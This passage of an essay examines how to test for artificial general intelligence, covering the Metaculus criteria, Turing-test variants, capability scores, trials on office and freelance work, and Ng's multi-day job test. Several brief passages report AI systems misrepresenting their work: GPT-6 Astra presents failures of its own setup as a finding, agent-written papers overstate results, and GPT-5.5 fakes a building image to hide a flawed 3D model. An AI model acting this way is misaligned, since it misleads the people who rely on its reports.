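| All four, others pass each independently | 66 | 7 | 90% |
| All four, a tenth of the others have a trick that works on every test | 66 | 92 | 42% |
| All four, one trick accounts for every false pass | 66 | 270 | 20% |

In the second row, the others pass with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the combined test is very good. In the last row, the combination is worse than a single test, because the three extra tests catch no system that has the trick but fail 24 more AGIs.

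A combined test is also worse at ruling out general intelligence. If the tests are independent, a machine that fails the combined test still has about a 4% chance of being an AGI, compared with less than 2% for a machine that fails a single test.

The Metaculus criteria are probably far from independent, because training on a huge amount of text helps a model with the Winograd schemas, the SAT, the 57 subjects, the programming and the conversation. *Montezuma's Revenge* and the model car depend on it much less, so they add the most protection against a false pass. But they are also the tests that a real AGI seems most likely to fail, since a system that could do any office job might, for example, be unable to control a robot's fingers.

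If passing the Turing test were sufficient, the other criteria could only wrongly exclude systems that had passed it. Including them makes sense only for someone who doubts that the test is sufficient.

### Where the criteria stand in late 2026

Models have met several of the criteria in substance, but meeting them formally is another matter.

| Criterion | Met in substance? | What a formal pass still needs |
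|---|---|---|
| Loebner-style Turing test | Probably, against ordinary judges | Skilled judges and a contest of the right type |
| Winograd schemas | Almost certainly | A score from the same system that passes the rest |
| SAT mathematics | Yes | Evidence of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Unclear | All 24 rooms within 100 hours of play |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Unclear | A well-designed test with images and audio |
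| Examinations in 57 subjects | Almost certainly | A score from the same system that passes the rest |
| Programming | Probably | 90% with one answer per problem |
| Model car | Doubtful | A demonstration by a robot |

The SAT is the clearest example. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. GPT-5.2 had already earned full marks in the University of Tokyo's science mathematics paper. Models this strong could easily score 600 on the SAT. But many SAT papers are online, so a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten. AI companies seldom publish what is in their training data.

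The evidence for programming is less direct. Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 53% a year early. Interview-level problems are generally easier, though getting 90% of them right on the first answer is still hard.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest part of the weak question because it is the only adversarial part. A judge who finds a weakness can spend the rest of the session probing it, while the questions on a printed exam are fixed. In the Finnish games with ChatGPT 5.2, which lasted longer than a Loebner round, interrogators did no better than chance, but they were not experts and asked few questions. The Loebner Prize ended after 2019, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, was resolved as "Ambiguous".

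One participant in the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible?* thought it would be amusing if a text-based system failed only because it couldn't play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Today's agents can look at a screen and press keys, so someone could at least run the test, though few companies have much reason to do so.

Developers have even less reason to attempt all four criteria together. A developer can settle the weak question by stating confidently and credibly that its system meets the criteria, but it would then be announcing that its product can pass as a person. Researchers gave the Turing tests and the examinations separately, with different instructions. GPT-5.2 comes closest to a joint result, because versions of it took both the Finnish test and the Tokyo examination.

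The forecasts also suggest that formalities are delaying the resolution of the weak question. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast date was 2050 in early 2020 and later moved to January 2026. That month passed without a result, although Todd says almost everyone was underestimating AI progress during this period.

In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was 17 October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the harder one. By mid-2026, the medians were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The forecast for the harder question had moved more than two and a half years earlier, and the forecast for the weak one about six weeks. The weak question's date had less room to move, but it would probably have moved more if the result depended mainly on better AI. Forecasters remained very unsure about both dates.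 The middle half of their distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one.

Some people also doubt that passing the test would show that a system is AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the winning system would fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the percentage means little. The creator worried, reasonably, that a rigid model that couldn't develop new capabilities for itself might still qualify.

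### Barnett's replacement

Barnett came to think his own criteria were out of date. In July 2022 he opened a new question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which he said defined AGI more thoroughly and clearly.

The old wording needed clarifying because it didn't specify who the judges should be or how many of them the machine had to fool, and it left Metaculus's administrators to decide whether a test was well designed. Under the new rules, the test lasts at least two consecutive hours. The judges and the human players must all have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails, and all must try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human players.

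Barnett also dropped the examinations, the programming test and the model car assembly task. One argument for dropping the examinations is that an expert with two hours can ask examination questions anyway, and can follow up on the answers. Without the assembly task, an AGI no longer fails because it can't handle physical objects.

The pass mark becomes more lenient as the number of human players grows. Suppose a judge meets five humans and one machine and has to name the machine. If she names a human, her verdict counts in the machine's favour, and a judge who guessed would name a human five times in six. The machine passes even if experts identify it half the time, which is three times as often as they would by guessing. With only one human player, the same rule requires the usual 50% win rate. Organisers could make the test easier by inviting more people, so they ought to fix the number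 beforehand.

In October 2025, the newer question's median forecast for a pass was 10 May 2029, about four years earlier than the median for Barnett's question. The car requirement in Barnett's question probably explains much of the difference, although the newer question had only 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as Barnett's.

### Milestones kept apart

A system passes a combined test only once it has passed every part, so the result doesn't show which abilities came first. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, treated conversation and school performance as separate milestones. They surveyed 21 people, most of them AI researchers, at a 2009 conference on AGI. Respondents estimated when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about eight), do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman.

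They agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three, but not on the order of those three. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report some of the reasons in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary for *h+ Magazine*. One respondent expected Nobel-quality work to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine in a Turing test has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the third-grade milestone might come first, since advances in language processing could let a program pass the exam without being as intelligent as the child. Arai later reached a similar conclusion about the Todai Robot and much older students.

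The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Some respondents asked which version of the test was meant, and the researchers encouraged them to assume a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, because chatbots might game the shorter test. AI Impacts suspected that people at such a conference were unusually optimistic about AI, but if the Finnish games count as a pass, the median 50% date of 2040 was about 14 years too late.

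The order of the milestones depends on which Turing test is used. Models passed the five-minute version in 2025. In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, though formally validating the result could take several years. If the solution holds up, it is arguably work of Nobel quality, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Forecasters in October 2025 didn't expect a machine to pass Barnett's two-hour test until 2029, so the respondent who thought great science would be easier than imitation may still be right about that test.

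## Whether AI models that pass are generally intelligent

For decades, people thought the Turing test was nearly impossible to pass and saw passing it as a strong indicator of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* Language models have now passed several versions of the test and outscored the best human candidates on the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Researchers can therefore check directly whether passing indicates general intelligence by giving these models, or closely related ones, other tasks.

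Semafor reported that in early 2026 both the physicist who invented the term AGI and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Others distrust such announcements. According to Fortune (2026), some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure it, while others say that companies like it because it is easy to claim progress towards a vague goal.

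### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure abilities that a pass might not demonstrate. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many kinds of tests and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow this theory, at least loosely.

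Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and count a total of 100 as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem, planning, understanding other minds | 0 | 7 |
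| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
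| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A written examination draws mostly on the first four abilities. GPT-5 scores 36 of the 40 points for these (90%), but only 21 of the other 60 (35%). An employer who saw a person score 90% on the first four would expect far more than 35% on the rest. This gap illustrates why Sühr and colleagues warned against giving human tests to language models.

GPT-5's most striking result is a score of zero for long-term memory storage. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story or film, repeating a short text exactly after a delay, and continuing to follow a user's correction without a reminder. A new employee does all of these in the first week. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless other software saves notes for it.

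GPT-5 also won 59% of its games in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute Turing test. The whole conversation fits within the text that the model can read at once. A model can therefore pass a Turing test of this length without the ability to remember things from one day to the next, which almost every adult has.

### Objections to the score

The framework is open to several criticisms, and the total suffers from them more than the profile does.

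Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. She would have passed Goertzel's college test but fallen well short of 100 on this scale, losing the 20 points for visual and auditory processing and some of the points for working memory, which includes remembering pictures and voices. A full score therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, though it may be sufficient.

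Equal weights also mean that a system with full marks for everything except on-the-spot reasoning would score 90, the same as a system with full marks for everything except speed on simple tasks. Most people would be much more hesitant to call the first one intelligent. Adding up the points lets strengths make up for an ability that is missing entirely. If the total were instead the geometric mean of the ten scores (the tenth root of their product), GPT-5's would fall from 57 to 0.

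Some of the questions seem demanding for a standard based on ordinary educated adults. One asks for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many people with degrees would get both wrong.

Workarounds pose a deeper problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities, and they worry that it might do well on general tasks by compensating for a missing one. Suppose an agent writes down everything it learns and searches its notes before each reply. Someone who cares only about competence would count this as memory, just as we don't mark down an employee for using a notebook. But notes help only if the agent knows what to write down and when to look it up, and they are a poor substitute for practice in skills such as riding a bicycle.

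The framework specifies tasks, and people check by hand whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two careful examiners might give the same model different scores.

GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and a later result suggests that its reasoning score, at least, no longer represents the best models. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out during play, came out in spring 2026 and was intended as a warning sign of true AGI. The best models then scored below 1%, and François Chollet, the researcher behind it, said that rapid improvement would mean real progress towards AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% by November. It reached this score with an adapter for OpenAI's models, and got 70.3% with the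 standard set-up. Even the lower score is a very large improvement in well under a year.

Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, nevertheless describes Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Staff at Every, a company of about 30 people, tried the model for their coding, writing and design work, and none of them switched to it. Other users were happier with it, particularly those working on difficult mathematics.

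### Work that an employer would accept

If a pass shows general intelligence, a model that passes should also do well at ordinary office work that nobody designed as a test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. Graders checked the output against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work.

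In October 2026, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered, so they could not necessarily do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been returned for revision or rejected if a human had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and produced a chart with too much information, whereas a human designer made a simple one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for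 judgement.

A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

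No model met the standard, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers remove every task that models master, the models will always fail the tasks that remain. How far the models fell short and what kind of mistakes they made are therefore more informative than the fact that they all failed.

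The Remote Labor Index is a larger test, made up of 240 paid freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score as the share of projects where the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others.

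Low scores on such tests don't necessarily mean that a model falls short of human-level intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI, which has the abilities of one educated adult, from economy-level AI, which has the specialised skills of a whole workforce. The freelance index is close to a test of economy-level AI. An excellent architect would fail most of the animation projects, and a randomly chosen adult might well score below 16%. Epoch's employees are also specialists, and they have had time to learn what their colleagues consider a good chart.

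These failures are evidence against the idea that a machine with top examination marks can do whatever a person with those marks could do, though they don't disprove general intelligence. A graduate with GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of statistics would probably have noticed that over a fifth of the runs had returned nothing because of the set-up.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

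By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence is clear. They make the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*. The four are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy, all at UC San Diego. They spent a year discussing the question before the comment was published, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California.

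Chen and colleagues argue that current AI systems would have satisfied Turing. These systems can do many of the intelligent things that people do, and the best ones can do more than one kind of task. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards and after a fair comparison, we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In their view, a fair comparison avoids bias in favour of the human way of being intelligent. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees.

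This standard rules out many of the usual objections to machine intelligence because they would also disqualify people. Models make things up, but people also misremember events and sincerely insist on their version. Lacking a body doesn't disqualify models either, since we don't think less of the mind of someone who is almost completely paralysed. Like models, many professors are good at some things and strangely bad at others. Models need far more text to learn a language than a child hears, but how they acquired the ability doesn't determine whether they have it.

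After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and his IQ was above average. Nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. If we judge GPT-5 by the same standard, its score of zero for memory storage doesn't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues are also impatient with critics who find a new requirement whenever a machine meets the last one, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" in a passage quoted in the notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026). The complaint is fair against anyone who accepted the Turing test as decisive until a machine passed it and then asked for something else without saying why.

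People can have good reasons to change their minds about a test. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess by searching very fast, so it was right to treat chess as weaker evidence of general intelligence than before. Psychologists listed memory among the main human abilities long before language models existed, so the requirement was not invented to exclude them.

Molaison's case also supports the critics' view. He was intelligent, but he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life and could not have learnt a new profession. Goertzel's student is supposed to get better at a subject over several years. If general intelligence includes that ability, Molaison had lost an important part of it, and a model that starts afresh with every conversation lacks the same part.

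*Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence and AGI as the same thing, though it considers the question itself the bigger problem. This seems right. An AI can be generally intelligent, in the sense that it handles a very wide range of problems sensibly, and still fall short of an educated adult in several respects. Chen and colleagues make a good case that AI is generally intelligent in this sense. Hendrycks and colleagues deny only that it matches an educated adult, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues.

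Another objection is that we should not compare people and models by their outputs alone, because we know how the models work. Engineers built them to predict text, whereas human minds are a natural phenomenon that we are still trying to explain. This is not enough to show that models lack intelligence, just as knowing that natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring doesn't tell us whether people can do algebra. But knowing how a model was made does affect how strongly a pass counts as evidence of intelligence. If we know that a model has read thousands of examination papers, we should be less impressed when it does well in the next one.

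### Famous proofs and ordinary judgement

The strongest evidence for the view of Chen and colleagues came after they published their comment. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

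No degree requires anything like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Undergraduates prove theorems that their lecturers already know how to prove, and even a doctorate requires only a modest new result. If a university degree is a sufficient test of general intelligence because the work is so hard, such a proof ought to be a better one.

Newell, Shaw and Simon reasoned about chess in much the same way, but the comparison with Claude is imperfect. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude models also write software, discuss poetry and take university entrance examinations. Fable 5.2 has even used robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, in some cases without specific training for the task. It is hard to think of a narrow trick that would cover all this. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who gave Fable 5.2 tasks ranging from hacking hardware to original academic research, called it "jagged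 AGI".

The jaggedness may arise because some answers are easier to check than others. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can determine for certain whether a formal proof is correct, so a model can try many approaches and learn from the successes without human feedback. No comparable check exists for whether a chart is too cluttered or whether the model has misunderstood what a colleague wanted. If this explanation is right, models should be strongest where answers are easy to check and weakest where only experienced people can judge them, which is roughly the pattern Hong and colleagues found.

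An experiment with AI agents as researchers fits the same explanation. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that produced 936 papers over 12 weeks. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the studies, and wrote them up. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Agents often overstated their findings and overlooked errors in their code when reviewers saw only the text of a paper. Running the code revealed flaws that reading had missed.

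The comparison probably favours the humans somewhat, since researchers abandon many dull projects before publishing anything, while the agents typically each took one study to publication. The Riemann hypothesis also shows that an average over 936 agents is a poor guide to what the best system can do with a well-chosen problem. But Riemann had already posed that problem in 1859, and deciding which questions are worth asking is a different skill. Examinations hardly test that skill in people or machines, because the examiner supplies the questions.

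This also explains why university examinations suit language models so well. Examiners have to mark hundreds of scripts consistently and defend the marks if a student appeals, so most questions have answers that a marking scheme can describe. Much of what Epoch's models got wrong is work that these examinations leave out.

### Grading performance and breadth separately

One response to such uneven abilities is to replace a single yes-or-no verdict with a more detailed rating. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scheme that grades how well a system performs and separately records whether it is narrow or general.

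| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
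| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 in the lowest general category, "Emerging AGI", and placed no system in the higher ones.

Under this scheme, Deep Blue gets a very high grade for performance but none for generality, so its victory at chess does not count as AGI. The scheme also allows for partial progress, which the Turing test and the college degree do not. All three ignore how a system works.

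The scheme is less helpful with a system whose abilities are as uneven as those of the 2026 models. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the level of the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, but the scheme doesn't define "most". Suppose we divide mental work into ten equal areas, and a model is at the 99th percentile in six of them and the 20th in the other four. The model is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if it means at least eight in ten. The choice of areas matters just as much, since splitting mathematics into five areas and putting all office work into one would favor a model that is better at mathematics than at office work.

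Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the machine with a representative sample of adults. This would settle whom to compare it with, but not how many weak areas it could have and still be generally intelligent.

### Days of unfamiliar work

In January 2026, Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the human judge but replaces the conversation with a job. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs an experience that lasts several days. For example, the candidate might train for a call centre job, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it works as well as a skilled person.

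This test corrects several faults. The judge doesn't reveal the task in advance, so a developer can't prepare the model for it as they could for a published benchmark. The machine doesn't have to hide its strengths. It also has to learn something and use it two days later. A 15-minute conversation never requires that, and a degree doesn't really require it of a model that has already read the textbooks.

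A participant in the forum discussion *The Batch* doubts that any test designed by people could be novel enough to stop a machine relying on familiar patterns. That standard seems too strict, because a new call-centre worker also relies on familiar patterns, since most complaints resemble earlier ones. The test needs details that the machine has not seen before, such as a particular company's refund policy and a particular angry customer, and a judge can easily invent those.

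The number of jobs is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a machine can't do one in ten of the jobs that a judge might choose. If the judge picks one job at random, the machine passes 90% of the time. With n jobs, its chance of getting through all of them is

0.9ⁿ

which falls below 5% only when n reaches 29. At three days each, that makes 87 working days. A judge who knows where models are weak could find the gap sooner, for example by choosing work that requires taste, but then the result depends on the judge's skill, as it does in the Turing test.

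Judging the work also takes expertise. In one of the freelance architecture projects, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. Only someone who opened the model in the right software would have noticed the flaws. When an AI judge replaced the human evaluators, it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high.

Ng's standard of a skilled professional is also too high for a test with many jobs. The machine would have to match a trained call-centre worker in the first week, a bookkeeper in the second and a graphic designer in the third, which no single person could do. A fairer test of human-level intelligence would compare the machine with a capable adult who was new to all the jobs and did the same series with the same training.
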